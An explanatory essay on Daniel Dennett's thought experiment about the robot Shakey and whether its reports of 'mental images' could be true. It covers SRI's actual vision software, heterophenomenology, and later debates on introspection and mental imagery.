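# Dennett's Shakey example: can a robot be right about its own mental images?

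## How did the robot Shakey tell a box from a pyramid?

"Shakey's mental images" is a thought experiment about what a machine, or a person, can truthfully report about its own workings. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines that Shakey, a real robot from the late 1960s, can talk, and asks how it should explain the way it tells boxes from pyramids. Shakey could answer that it draws lines on images in its mind's eye. The puzzle is whether that answer could be right even though nothing in the robot's computer is literally an image.

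The example comes from a chapter on how a science of consciousness should handle what people report about their own minds. Dennett spends several pages explaining what Shakey did before he presents an imagined conversation with the robot, which makes little sense without some of that background.

### The robot

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed Shakey, a research robot, between 1966 and 1972 with money from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Dennett credits the robot to Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and their colleagues. Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera and a range-finder on top and wire whiskers around the edge to detect bumps. Its computer was far too big to fit on board, so one radio link carried commands and sensor readings between the two, and another carried the television picture. *Shakey the Robot*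 (Nilsson 1984), a selection from SRI's technical reports, describes two complete versions of the system, one finished in 1969 and the other in 1971. The second had much-improved programs and a new computer with 192K words of memory, a little under a megabyte.

Users typed their requests in a restricted form of English. Dennett's example is an order to push a box off a platform, a task that also appears in the Creative Computing article *The Thinking Computer* (1977). Shakey had no arm and could not reach the box from the floor, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box off. In *Shakey the robot*, a captioned photograph from a book on robotics, Moravec (1998) writes that Shakey carried out its plans over a period of hours, and then only "on a very good day". Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) nonetheless call the robot a seminal contribution to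 AI in *Shakey*, a retrospective co-written by Nilsson.

The researchers also made Shakey's surroundings as easy as they could to make out in camera images. They painted the objects red, grey or white with no markings, chose floor tiles without a visible pattern, and used overhead lighting that almost eliminated shadows. They had first used black paint for contrast, but the range-finder needed some reflected light, so they switched to red, which was still dark enough in the camera images.

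### From camera frame to verdict

Dennett first rejects two explanations of how Shakey could sort objects by shape. One is that a tiny person inside watches a screen and presses buttons, and the other is that a human operator steers the robot from outside by radio. Both explanations are empty because they leave the seeing to somebody who can already see.

In Dennett's account, Shakey's camera supplies a single grainy frame, which the program cleans and sharpens. The program then finds the boundaries between light and dark and marks them in white to produce a line drawing. It places templates over the points where lines meet to sort these vertices by type. Finally, a set of rules called the "line semantics" program uses the vertex types to identify the object as a box or a pyramid.

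Dennett shows that counting is enough to find the boundaries, the step that sounds most like it needs an eye. If the camera's picture is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each dark (0) or light (1), then reading it row by row gives a string of 10,000 digits. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 such strings, a number 3,011 digits long, and only a minute fraction are pictures of boxes.

If a frame is dark on the left and light on the right, with the boundary after the 40th pixel of each row, the string repeats a pattern of 40 zeros followed by 60 ones. The change from 0 to 1 comes after digit 40, then after 140, 240 and so on, up to 9,940. A program that counts along the string and finds the same change every 100 digits has found a vertical edge. If the edge slants to the right by one pixel per row, the changes come after 40, 141 and 242, at intervals of 101. At a horizontal edge, the digits go from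 mostly zeros to mostly ones and stay that way for whole rows. The program has to tolerate exceptions because a real frame has stray light and dark specks.

Dennett doesn't mention that the digits in the same string also change from 1 back to 0 after digits 100, 200, 300 and so on, just as regularly. Nothing in the room corresponds to these changes. They only mark where one row ends and the next begins, and the program can ignore them because the programmer has built in the row length. The numbering preserves the picture's two-dimensional layout, since the pixel in row r and column c is always digit 100(r − 1) + c. Its right-hand neighbour is one digit further along, and the pixel below it is 100 further along.

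Shakey then examines the vertices, which Dennett sorts into five types. In an L, two lines meet at a corner. In a T, one line stops against the side of another, and in an X, two lines cross. An arrow and a Y each have three lines meeting at a point. In an arrow, one of the angles between neighbouring lines is greater than 180 degrees. In a Y, all three angles are less than 180 degrees, as at the near corner of a box. Dennett's rule is that a Y means the object is a box, because a pyramid will not project one from any vantage point. He admits to oversimplifying here, and the extent can be worked out with elementary geometry.

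A Y appears on a solid block where three faces meet and all three are visible to the camera. A square pyramid standing on its base has no such point. Four faces meet at the tip, so the image shows four lines there if the camera is high enough to take in all four faces. From lower down, the tip lies on the pyramid's outline, and the lines there leave an angle of more than 180 degrees on the background side, so they don't form a Y. Three faces meet at each bottom corner, but one of them is the base, which is hidden against the floor. The rule therefore holds for a square pyramid in this position. It fails for a pyramid with a triangular base, because from above the three sloping faces meet at the tip in a Y. It can also fail if the square pyramid is tipped onto its side so that its base is visible.

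The rule also misses some boxes. Shakey's camera stood about four feet off the floor, so it looked down on anything lower. When it faced the corner of a low box, the image showed the top and two sides, which met in a Y at the near top corner. When it faced one side squarely, the image showed only the top and that side. If a box was taller than the camera, its top was out of view. A Y needs three visible faces, so neither of these last two views contained one. If every pyramid is square and upright, a Y vertex therefore proves that an object is a box, but some views of a box don't show one.

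The rule could be much worse and still serve Dennett's purpose, which is to give an example of a "stupid", mechanical step. Comparing digits, counting to 100 and matching templates require no understanding of boxes, or of anything else, in any part of the computer, but in the right order these steps do the job of the little man at the screen.

### The monitor

People in the laboratory could follow the process on a computer monitor, where a picture of a box appeared, grew cleaner, and acquired white outlines. Dennett imagines them becoming dizzy when they realised that Shakey was not looking at the monitor or any other screen. If someone unplugged the monitor, the robot would go on analysing its camera frames exactly as before. The display was for the observers, but the idea of it also helped the designers, whose task would have been almost unimaginable if they had not thought of all those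 digits as a picture.

Dennett says that in one strict sense, Shakey was not processing images when the monitor was off. The last real image is the one the lens projects onto the camera's light-sensitive surface. After that there are only digits, which can be stored anywhere in the computer's memory as long as their addresses record which pixel is next to which. But the operations on the digits parallel the events on the screen. For example, where a white line appears on the monitor, the program has changed a corresponding set of digits. In that sense, which Dennett calls strict but metaphorical, Shakey does detect boxes by a series of image transformations.

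Shakey's "images" are images only in a metaphorical sense. A picture on a screen has a size, a colour and an orientation, but the digits in the computer have none of these. Dennett turns this into a riddle about an image that is neither bigger nor smaller than the Mona Lisa. Other properties do carry over. One can work out whether one edge lies to the left of another, or how many pixels long an edge is, from either the digits or the screen, with the same result. This is why it is tempting to call the digits an image, and why doing so is not simply a mistake.

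### What SRI's programs did

Dennett presents the story as largely true, though "somewhat simplified and embellished". SRI's reports support his account of the images, but he simplified or embellished more in describing the boxes and pyramids.

Shakey's world seems to have contained no pyramids. Nilsson lists only boxes and wedges (blocks with triangular and rectangular faces). The Y rule would have failed to tell these apart, because three faces meet at every corner of a wedge. When a wedge stands on its triangular end, its near top corner makes the same Y as a box's.

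The line drawings were real enough. Nilsson (1970), in *Research on Intelligent Automata*, sets out how the system produced them as of early 1969, and the route was longer than Dennett's:

- The computer stored the television picture as an array of 120 by 120 points, each with one of 16 levels of brightness.
- It picked out the points that differed enough from their immediate neighbours.
- It ran small masks, seven points square, over the whole result. Each mask responded to a short line segment in one of 16 directions.
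- It linked segments that lay close together and pointed the same way, and threw out the strays.
- It fitted one long straight line to each group, then closed the gaps at the corners, going back to the original picture data to see which way of joining the ends had the best support.

But the system used the drawing only to find empty floor; identifying objects was still a goal. Another program followed the lines nearest the bottom of the picture to mark off the empty floor in front of the robot, and the system entered that area on its map as safe to drive over. Nilsson explains that each stage made errors that carried over to the next, and that the finished drawings often had missing or extra lines. Such errors are a serious problem for a rule like Dennett's, since one missing line turns a Y into an L.

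SRI's researchers also tried starting from regions of the picture instead of lines. *Scene Analysis Using Regions* (Brice and Fennema, 1970) describes a program that divides the picture into small patches of constant brightness and merges them until the large ones correspond to the floor, a wall or the face of an object. In an appendix to Nilsson's 1984 volume, Richard Duda describes the group's only complete program for telling boxes from wedges, which used a similar method. It fitted straight lines to the borders of the merged regions, labelled each region by properties such as shape, brightness and position, and then grouped neighbouring faces into objects.

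The 1971 robot normally did without even this. Its executive program called short routines with narrow jobs, such as finding an object's exact position when its rough position was already on file, and never ran a general analysis of a scene. That position-finding routine aimed the camera, used the stored map to work out where the wall met the floor, and erased everything above that line. It identified the floor by its area, shape, brightness and place in the picture, treated likely-looking neighbouring regions as the object's faces, and traced their lower edge to find where the corners touched the ground. In one planned experiment, the researchers would put an unknown object in the robot's path. The system would measure the object, enter it in the model as "BOX3" and assume it was pushable, but Nilsson mentions no test of whether it was a box.

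Under a ground rule from 1966, the group deliberately avoided extensive research on visual pattern recognition, because it wanted to put its effort into planning and control and thought that existing recognition methods would do. Creative Computing suggests that using plain objects to simplify the problem could have made it harder, because boxes and wedges have few expected sizes and rarely any surroundings that would help a program guess what they are.

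None of this affects the point Dennett needs, which is that both systems operated on something that was not an image, in ways a person would naturally describe as operations on one. A picture in the 1971 system was a file of numbers on a disk, 120 or 240 picture elements to a side. The 1969 array was also made of numbers, and researchers could display it when they wanted to inspect it. The 1969 programs did something very close to drawing lines. The later region programs merged patches first and then fitted lines to their borders, so a talking Shakey that claimed to outline edges in its mind's eye would have described the older software better than the newer.

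## Which of Shakey's answers about itself would be true?

The real Shakey could not have held a conversation about its own vision, so Dennett combines it with SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. SHRDLU took typed commands in English, moved simulated blocks, and answered questions about what it was doing. It could remember and discuss its plans as well as carry them out, as Winograd explains in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*.

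In SHRDLU's best-known session, the user asks the program about a pyramid it has moved, then keeps asking why. The program replies that it wanted to get rid of the pyramid, then that it was cleaning off a cube, and after two more steps that the user had told it to. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a set of notes on the session, explains that these answers come from the program's tree of subgoals, which records which task served which. Each "why" moves one step up the tree. The wording was mostly what Dennett calls "canned", meaning that Winograd had composed the sentences and templates in advance. Dennett's hybrid answers in the same way. It says that it moved the ramp so that it could roll up onto the platform, that it did that to push the box off, and that it did that because someone told it to.

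Then comes the question of how it tells the boxes from the pyramids. SHRDLU is no guide here, because it never had to see anything. Dennett offers three replies that the designers could build in:

- **The digit answer:** Shakey scans each string of 10,000 digits from its camera, looking for certain patterns.
- **The image answer:** Shakey finds the boundaries between light and dark, draws white lines around them in its mind's eye, and looks at the vertices. If it finds a Y vertex, for instance, it knows it has a box.
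- **The intuition answer:** Shakey doesn't know. Some things just look boxy.

Dennett calls each answer "true in its way", because they all describe the same processing at different levels of detail. The digit answer is the closest to the program, though an engineer could go further down and talk about voltages. The image answer sums up thousands of operations on digits in a few steps. The intuition answer gives only the verdict. It is true if Shakey means that the verdict arrives without any reasons attached, but false if it means that no analysis took place. Dennett compares a Shakey that can say no more than this to a person who, when asked how they tell the word "sun" from "shun", can only say that one sounds like "sun" and the other like "shun".

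### What reaches the speech program

Which answer Shakey can give depends largely on its access, meaning the information about its inner processing that reaches the part that produces its reports. Dennett had already defined access more exactly in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), which distinguishes three kinds.

One routine in a program has computational access to another when it can use what the other has worked out. Dennett borrows an example from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who complained that chess programs of the time gave their executive routines too little of this access. The routine that evaluated a line of play reduced its whole search to a single number, which didn't help in deciding what kind of move to consider next. A Shakey with only the intuition answer has the same problem. Its speech program receives only the word "box", so it can't give any more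 detail when questioned further.

Public access is what people outside a program can learn about its workings. To follow a program's progress, programmers add a print-out routine and link it to the intermediate steps they want to see. Dennett stresses that this takes extra work, since the information a program uses to control its actions doesn't automatically reach the print-out. He compares Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, with Ron Nessen, the White House press secretary. The public couldn't learn much of what Kissinger knew, because Nessen didn't know it. In the same way, Shakey could push the right object every time yet be unable to report how it recognised it.

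The last kind, personal access, is a person's access to what they are conscious of. In his paper, Dennett tries to build it out of the other two, a much more ambitious project. Which of Shakey's answers are true doesn't depend on that project's success, or on whether Shakey is conscious.

The 1978 paper also sketches how a report might come about. A speech component can draw only on what has reached a special short-term memory. A control component queries that memory and retrieves an answer, if there is one. It can then pass the answer on unchanged, censor it, interpret it using other information, or draw inferences from it.

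On this plan, designers who wanted the image answer would have the vision program send the edges and vertices it found to memory, but not the comparisons of digits that produced them. For the digit answer, they would send the comparisons too. The robot's answers would then be very tedious, since reading out a single frame at three digits a second would take about 55 minutes. Dennett suggests there may be good engineering reasons to leave such detail out.

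However much the designers include, Shakey will be unable to answer some questions. If it gives the image answer, it can't explain how it draws white lines on its mental images or how it identifies a vertex as an arrow. If the designers add the digit comparisons, it still can't explain how it compares two digits. They could write another routine to report on that step, but then Shakey couldn't explain how the new routine works.

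### With the monitor unplugged

Suppose the designers choose the image answer. Someone then unplugs the observers' monitor without telling Shakey. Dennett asks whether the observers may now tell Shakey that it only thinks it is processing images.

Dennett writes that if Shakey realistically imitated a person, it might retort that the observers were in no position to tell it what was going on in its own mind. A more sophisticated Shakey might grant that image processing was perhaps only an allegory for what it was doing, though it felt overwhelmingly inclined to describe its activity that way. Dennett says the observers could then tell Shakey that its metaphor was "entirely apt".

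Dennett comes close to treating the image answer as true and the digit answer as the mistake. The monitor never played any part in the robot's vision, so unplugging it removes nothing that the image answer describes. Readers can easily misremember the example as a story about a deluded robot, with the digit answer as the truth.

Shakey would be mistaken if it insisted that its images were literally pictures, with a size and a colour like those on the screen. It would also be claiming more than it could tell from the inside. In the 1978 paper, Dennett argues that people have no direct access to the structure of the events inside them that carry information. The same goes for Shakey. Its speech program receives only the information that there is an edge here and a Y vertex there, and this would be the same whether the computer kept the frame as a glowing picture or as numbers scattered through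 its memory. Shakey can therefore report that it finds edges and then checks corners, but not what the edges and corners are made of.

An essay in Dennett's collection *Brainstorms* (1978) proposes defining mental images as whatever normally causes people to believe that they have mental images, and leaves scientists to find out whether the name is accurate. Dennett cites the atom as a precedent. Scientists came to define atoms as the smallest units of a chemical element. When physicists split them, the name, which means "uncuttable", turned out to be wrong, but nobody concluded that there were no atoms. By this definition, Shakey's mental images are its arrays of digits, which are real even though "images" is a bad name for them.

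Dennett does treat a different robot's report as false. He imagines "diabolical" designers who rig Shakey to say that its television input drives an internal chisel, which carves a solid shape out of a block of mental clay. Shakey adds that if its homunculus (a little man inside) can sit on the shape, it's a box, and if he falls off, it's a pyramid. Dennett says this report has no "truth-preserving interpretation", meaning that no reading of it, even as metaphor, makes it true of the real process. This Shakey is confabulating, which means sincerely giving an account of its own processing that it has made up without realising it.

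Dennett returned to the subject in 2007 and listed five things that a report of mental imagery might be: babble, a lie, a sincere fiction, a truth told in metaphor, or a truth about some nonphysical realm. The image answer is a truth told in metaphor, and the clay story is a sincere fiction. Neither is babble, since anyone can understand them, or a lie, since Shakey isn't trying to mislead anyone. A truth about a nonphysical realm would require images outside the hardware, but nobody has a reason to look for those because Shakey's designers can account for every step without them. The list doesn't cover the digit answer or the intuition answer, since neither mentions images.

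### How close a fit?

A generous enough interpreter can read almost any statement as true, so comparing the image answer with the clay story requires a standard for how well each fits the program. One way to compare them is to check whether each part of what Shakey says corresponds to something in Dennett's simplified vision program.

| What Shakey says | What the program does |
|---|---|
| *Image answer:* it finds light-dark boundaries | It finds changes between 0 and 1 that recur at regular intervals |
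| It draws white lines around them | It changes the digits at those places |
| It looks at the vertices | It matches templates to the points where lines meet |
| A Y vertex means a box | It applies the same rule |
| *Clay story:* television input drives a chisel | It receives a camera frame, but nothing carves |
| The chisel shapes a block of clay | Nothing corresponds |
| The homunculus sits or falls off | It reaches a verdict, but not by testing what could sit on the object |

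Dennett says the clay story bears "no regular relationship" to what is going on in Shakey, which is slightly too strong. The story starts with a real camera and ends with a real verdict, and a determined interpreter could take "the homunculus sits" as a colourful way to say that the program has found a Y. But everything between the camera and the verdict is invented, and it leads to wrong predictions.

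Suppose Shakey faces one side of a low box squarely, a view with no Y vertex. Someone who believed the image answer would expect the Y rule to miss this box, while someone who believed the clay story would expect no trouble, since a carved box has a flat top to sit on whichever side the camera sees. Or suppose a programmer deletes one of the three lines that meet in a Y. The image answer gives a reason to expect a different verdict, but the clay story doesn't, because it doesn't involve lines.

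Dennett's own standard is looser. He says researchers could reasonably claim to have found what people were talking about if they found events in the brain with enough of the "defining" properties of the things people report. If the resemblance was only minor, people were mistaken. He illustrates the second case with an imaginary announcement that Santa Claus is real and is a tall, thin violinist in Miami named Fred Dudley, who hates children and never buys gifts.

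Dennett gives no number for "enough", and in 2007 he conceded that it takes a judgment call. His example was a shaman who says that demons inhabit a patient who turns out to have bacteria. Dennett calls the question of whether the shaman was right "ultimately political". This example is less favourable to metaphor than Shakey's case, because it shows that a metaphor that explains one thing can mislead about another. Talk of demons correctly suggests that something has entered the patient's body and made it ill, but wrongly suggests that someone could bargain with it.

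Dennett also pointed out that programmers hardly notice this kind of metaphor. They describe a computer in terms of what its software does, and treat these descriptions as simply true. If we went further and used "image" for anything that does an image's job, such as keeping track of which points are next to which, the image answer would be literally true. This would change the word's meaning but not the robot, and it wouldn't make the clay story true, because nothing in the program does the job of the clay.

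### The missing connection

In 2007 Dennett made a more serious concession, that he had "slid past" the question of how to extend Shakey's limited powers of speech so that its reports would draw on some level of its visual processing. He explained that the existing techniques for getting computers to converse were hugely unrealistic as models of human speech, so the details would have bogged readers down, and that he saw no obstacle in principle to improving them. He allowed that the omission might hide a fatal flaw in the example, but as far as he knew nobody had developed that objection.

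Suppose the designers store the image answer as a fixed sentence, and the computer prints it whenever someone asks how Shakey recognises boxes. The sentence is as true as before, on the same interpretation. But Shakey would print it even with the camera disconnected. It would also print it if SRI replaced the line-drawing software with a program that merged patches of similar brightness, and then the sentence would be false. The sentence would reflect what the designers knew when they wrote it, and nothing about Shakey's processing would have reached its speech program. A stored clay story would be printed in the same way, and only the designers' honesty would make the image answer true and the clay story false.

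Shakey's answer about images therefore reports its processing only if that processing helps determine what Shakey says. Finding an interpretation that makes the answer true is not enough. The wording can still be stored in advance, as it was in the program SHRDLU. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, SHRDLU replied that it could not explain a non-existent event. Its phrases were ready-made, but its record of what it had done determined which one it used.

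Shakey's designers could do something similar for vision. When Shakey sees a box corner-on, a perfect line drawing has nine lines and one Y vertex. The vision program could store its counts of both in memory for the speech program to put into a template. If it missed one of the lines that make the Y, the report would change to eight lines and no Y. This is little more than the print-out routine that Dennett described in 1978, so the flaw can be fixed in a robot.

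The example leaves open where the metaphor comes from. A programmer would have to decide whether the template mentioned lines in the mind's eye or changes in a string of digits, and the same counts could go into either. In Dennett's story Shakey feels "overwhelmingly inclined" to talk about images, but in a robot that answers from a template, the inclination would be the programmer's choice of words. Dennett's 1978 paper doesn't settle the matter either. He leaves the form of the information in memory to engineers and admits that stopping short of such structural detail is "more or less well-motivated handwaving". People talk about their mental images though nobody wrote templates for them, and the example doesn't explain how they come to do so.

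## What does the example show about human introspection?

People who say they picture things in the mind's eye are in much the same position as Shakey, except that nobody has a copy of their program to check which operations those words describe. Dennett wanted scientists to be able to use such statements without first deciding whether they are true. He called his method heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology (the description of conscious experience) of someone else.

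### Recording how things seem

The method starts with a tape recording of what a subject says. Dennett has three stenographers transcribe it independently, so that the experimenter's hopes don't influence the transcript. Even typing involves some interpretation. If a subject says that a spot is moving "from reft to light", the typists will correct the slip, probably without noticing, because they know English and can tell what the speaker meant.

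The experimenter then treats the subject's words as assertions, questions and answers from someone who has beliefs and reasons for speaking. Pressing a button can also count as an assertion if the subject knows beforehand what it means. People sometimes say what they think a listener wants to hear, so the experimenter asks subjects to say what they believe and hides which answer would be welcome.

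Together, these beliefs describe the world as it seems to the subject. Dennett compares this step to reading a novel. Readers agree that Sherlock Holmes is smarter than Watson without believing that either man existed, and nobody asks how Conan Doyle knew the colour of Holmes's easy chair. Similarly, researchers can agree on what a subject's mental image is like, according to the subject, while disagreeing completely about what is happening in the brain. They ask only afterwards what in the brain, if anything, the beliefs are about.

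Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, admits that withholding judgment on whether subjects' reports are true can be "somewhat creepy". If someone ran into the laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that the subject believes the building is on fire, and then ask what it is like to think so. The method also leaves open whether the speaker is conscious. Dennett concedes that a researcher could interpret everything a talking computer said as beliefs about its conscious states without confirming that it had such states.

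Dennett uses an invented forest god called Feenoman to illustrate the difference between recording a belief and sharing it. Anthropologists who don't believe in Feenoman study a tribe that does. Some informants say the god has blue eyes and others say brown. The anthropologists note the disagreements, clear up the ones they can, and compile a full description. The tribe is the final authority on this description, because it only sets out what the tribe believes, but not on whether Feenoman exists or what he is like if he does.

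Suppose the anthropologists then discover that the stories come from a man in the forest who secretly heals the sick. He has brown eyes and no supernatural powers. The believers were right that someone was doing good works and wrong about much of the rest. Whether to announce that Feenoman is real depends on how many of Feenoman's important traits the man shares. If the stories had come from odd noises in the trees, the cause of the beliefs would not have resembled Feenoman at all.

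Shakey's answer about its images is like the first case, with the arrays of digits playing the role of the man in the forest. The question for human introspection is which case people's reports resemble.

### From Shakey to people

Dennett concludes that a sincere report settles how things seem to the speaker but is "at best an uncertain guide" to what is going on inside. In the Shakey example, the robot that talks about images and the robot that talks about clay are equally sincere, but neither can check its account against the program, so sincerity isn't enough to show that either account is accurate.

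One possible counterexample is enough to show that sincerity doesn't guarantee accuracy. It doesn't show how often people are wrong, or that they confabulate at all. Those claims need evidence from studies of people. Dennett grants that human vision works quite differently from Shakey's, and the clay robot confabulates only because its imaginary makers designed it to. Near the end of the book, after attacking other philosophers' thought experiments for misleading the imagination, he asks whether his own, including Shakey, are equally suspect.

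The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected some of the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by to choose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

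People's stated reasons can't have been the whole explanation, since no pair was better than the others. But position may not have been a step in anyone's thinking either. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people might have followed a shopper's habit of looking from left to right and holding off on the first pairs they saw. Someone could have described that habit correctly and still denied that position mattered. The study also concerns the causes of a choice, and a person could be right about having a picture in mind without knowing those causes.

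In *Mental imagery*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002) points out that people looking at a scene feel that they take in a detailed panorama, although a single glance gives them only sketchy and unstable information. When experimenters alternate two versions of a picture, people find it extremely hard to spot the difference, even if it is large and near the centre. Pylyshyn thinks it reasonable to expect introspection to be just as poor a guide to the form of mental images. He is extrapolating from seeing to imagining, but researchers have also tested imagery directly.

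### Do people rotate pictures in their heads?

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of line drawings. The subjects pressed one button if the drawings showed the same object from different angles and another if they showed different objects. Most said they rotated one of the figures in the mind's eye to see whether it would match the other. The time they took increased almost linearly with the angle between the two views. Practised subjects took about one more second for each additional 60 degrees.

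Dennett cites this work as evidence that psychologists already practise heterophenomenology. The subjects always said that they were rotating images, and if researchers had just believed them, there would have been nothing to test. The timings support the subjects, since some process in them evidently took longer when there was further to turn, but they don't show whether that process involved anything like a picture.

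Thompson (2006), in *Look again*, explains that for the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, a mental image has a group of points for each part of an object, and the groups are arranged relative to one another as the parts are. The points need not be laid out like a picture anywhere in the brain. Kosslyn compares them to an array in a computer, whose entries count as close together or far apart only because of how a program reads them. Shakey had images in this same sense, so if Kosslyn is right, people's reports of their mental images are at least as apt as the robot's.

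Pylyshyn replies that such a "functional" space explains nothing, because a theorist can give it whatever properties fit the data. Shakey's computer, for example, can fetch the first and last of 10,000 digits about as easily as two neighbouring ones. If it took longer to get from one side of the "image" to the other, that would be because someone had programmed it to pass through all the points in between, so calling the digits an image wouldn't explain the delay.

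His own explanation is that people use what they know about the world, often without realising it, to simulate what they would see. He imagines a box that emits long and short pulses. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single short ones, except after one combination. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", but an engineer could study the wiring for years without discovering this. In the same way, people asked to scan across an imagined map may take longer over greater distances because they know that greater distances take longer to cross on a real one.

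Pylyshyn presents the claim that imagery is no different from other reasoning as a starting hypothesis, and he admits that he doesn't really believe it. He complains that nobody has specified the difference properly.

Evidence from the brain might settle the matter in Kosslyn's favour. In primates, V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, roughly preserves the layout of the retina. Kosslyn's later theory places mental images in areas like this. If imagining a triangle produced triangular activity there, people's reports would be more literally true than Shakey's, because part of the brain would contain a shape rather than just numbers representing one.

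Pylyshyn objects that the scenes people imagine have a three-dimensional structure that was never present on the retina or in V1. The monitor in the Shakey laboratory also showed a real picture, but the robot did not use it. Even if researchers found a perfect triangle of activity in the brain, they would still have to show that the brain uses the shape, for example by disturbing part of it and finding that people make mistakes about the corresponding part of what they imagine.

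Recordings from individual neurons give a different reason to take the reports seriously. In *A Shared Code for Perceiving and Imagining Objects in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Varun Wadia and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in patients who had electrodes in a brain region that helps people recognise objects. For about 80 per cent of the neurons that responded to pictures, the response depended on how far an object lay along some combination of visual features. When the patients imagined objects, about 40 per cent of these neurons showed the same code as during seeing.

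This finding supports the common claim that imagining is like seeing, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up the resemblance. The neurons' firing rates encode an object's features, but a neuron's location doesn't correspond to a point in a scene, so this region doesn't hold a literal picture. For this region, at least, "I see it in my mind's eye" is true in roughly the way Shakey's answer is.

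### Does a report of an image say anything about the brain?

The philosopher Evan Thompson thinks this comparison misreads what people say. Someone who reports matching two figures by visualising one of them turning is describing what they did and how they experienced it, not how their brain stores shapes. Finding no picture in the brain therefore wouldn't show that they were mistaken, just as finding no red neurons wouldn't show that nobody imagines red buses.

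Thompson adds that both Kosslyn and Pylyshyn get the experience wrong, because both assume that imagining seems like looking at an inner picture. On his account, which draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, to visualise something is to imagine seeing it. A person who visualises a friend's kitchen is thinking of the kitchen, and has no sense of a picture in between. If so, the belief in pictures in the head is an error made by theorists. Dennett answers that "we are all theorists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* gives him some support, describing the picture theory as deeply entrenched in everyday language and thinking.

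Dennett can accept much of Thompson's first point. His method records what subjects claim, and if they claim nothing about how the brain stores an image, there is no such claim to refute. But someone who reports rotating a mental image is committed to a claim about the process, and that claim can be wrong. If Shepard and Metzler had found that people matched figures equally fast at every angle, they would have had reason to doubt that anyone was turning anything gradually.

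Thompson's objection is a more serious problem for the comparison between people and Shakey. Dennett doesn't ask readers to suppose that the robot has experiences, so only its program can make its answer true, but a person's report might be true of their experience regardless of what is in their brain.

Thompson also denies that experiences are the same as beliefs about experiences. People can be in a mood for hours, or absorbed in a skilled activity, without forming any belief about what it is like. Dennett had argued that researchers gain nothing by looking for experiences beyond the ones people believe they have, because any extra experiences would be as inaccessible to the subject as to everyone else. He added that if people believe they have experiences that they don't have, science has to explain the belief.

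The first half of this argument is weak. People may be able to notice an experience they haven't yet noticed, and a good interviewer may draw their attention to it. Thompson cites an experiment on visual perception in which careful reports of this kind helped researchers find patterns in brain activity that they would normally have treated as noise.

Dennett would count that experiment as heterophenomenology. He rules out only using oneself as the sole subject and publishing the result as established fact. He and Thompson hardly differ on how to run the experiment, but Thompson calls the work "second-person" because researchers have to talk with their subjects, while Dennett calls it "third-person" because researchers can check what the subjects say.

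### Novelists and witnesses

Dennett promises subjects "total, dictatorial authority" over the account of how things seem to them. In *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2006) asks what this authority covers and compares the subject to a witness in court. Witnesses have the final say on what their testimony is, but they may still be making it all up. If Dennett is offering only this much, the authority is real but has little value.

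If Dennett means that people can't be wrong about what their experience is like, he contradicts himself, because he also holds that they are often wrong about it, for example when they say they see the whole visual field in rich detail. Schwitzgebel considers a way to reconcile the two claims. His five-year-old son thought the refrigerator light was always on, because it was on whenever he looked. The boy was wrong about the light but right that it was *as if* the light were always on. Perhaps people are right in this sense about what seeing is like. Schwitzgebel rejects the idea, because "what it is like" normally refers to the experience itself and not to something the experience resembles. People could also be mistaken about the resemblance.

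In a later work, Dennett suggested that people's reports of their experience might sometimes be wrong even though no one could correct them. Schwitzgebel imagines a traveller who is the only person ever to visit an island and comes back describing a flower. The traveller is the best authority on the flower, but botanists who know the flowers on the neighbouring islands could still have good reason to say the description is wrong. Researchers who know enough about vision could correct a report of experience in the same way.

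Schwitzgebel also objects to comparing reports of experience to fiction. Doyle couldn't be wrong about Holmes's chair because there was no chair. But people who describe their experience are trying to state facts, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is uncharitable to treat them as novelists.

The book offers a partial defence. Dennett writes that the fiction belongs to the theorist and might "prove to be true after all", and that researchers ignore the possibility of error only "at this point". But he also calls the subjects unwitting creators of fiction. His reply to Schwitzgebel uses a better comparison. Cavemen brought into the present would have to describe a pencil as something like a slender woody plant with a black centre that marks square white leaves, and people describing their own minds may be equally short of words.

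Schwitzgebel liked the caveman example but pointed out that the cavemen are not writing fiction, since there is a real pencil for them to describe well or badly. Shakey's answer about images also describes something real, because it is a metaphor for what actually happens in the computer. The comparison with novels works while a researcher is writing down what the subject says, but Schwitzgebel is right that it is misleading once the researcher starts to check the account.

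### What people have that Shakey may lack

Dennett expects some readers to object that this leaves out the main thing, which is that people, unlike Shakey, are conscious of something that is really there and report it. The method can record this conviction like any other, but having the conviction doesn't show that it is true, since Shakey would insist on its images just as firmly with the monitor unplugged.

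Finding a real image inside someone's head would not give that person special knowledge of it either. Dennett (1987), in *Commentary on Cam*, asks the reader to imagine drawing a duck-rabbit, a figure that can be seen as either animal. The artist can declare which animal it is meant to be, but anyone who watched it being drawn can describe the lines just as well. Dennett says that a person with an image in their head could likewise decide how to interpret it, but would have no more direct access to it than to the drawing.

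The philosopher Philip Cam asked what people are referring to when they say of such a figure, "Now it looks like this and now it looks like that". Dennett conceded that his earlier answer, which treated the remark as shorthand for descriptions that are hard to put into words, was not very convincing. He now said that the remark might refer to two images or to some other data structure, and that the speaker isn't in a position to decide which.

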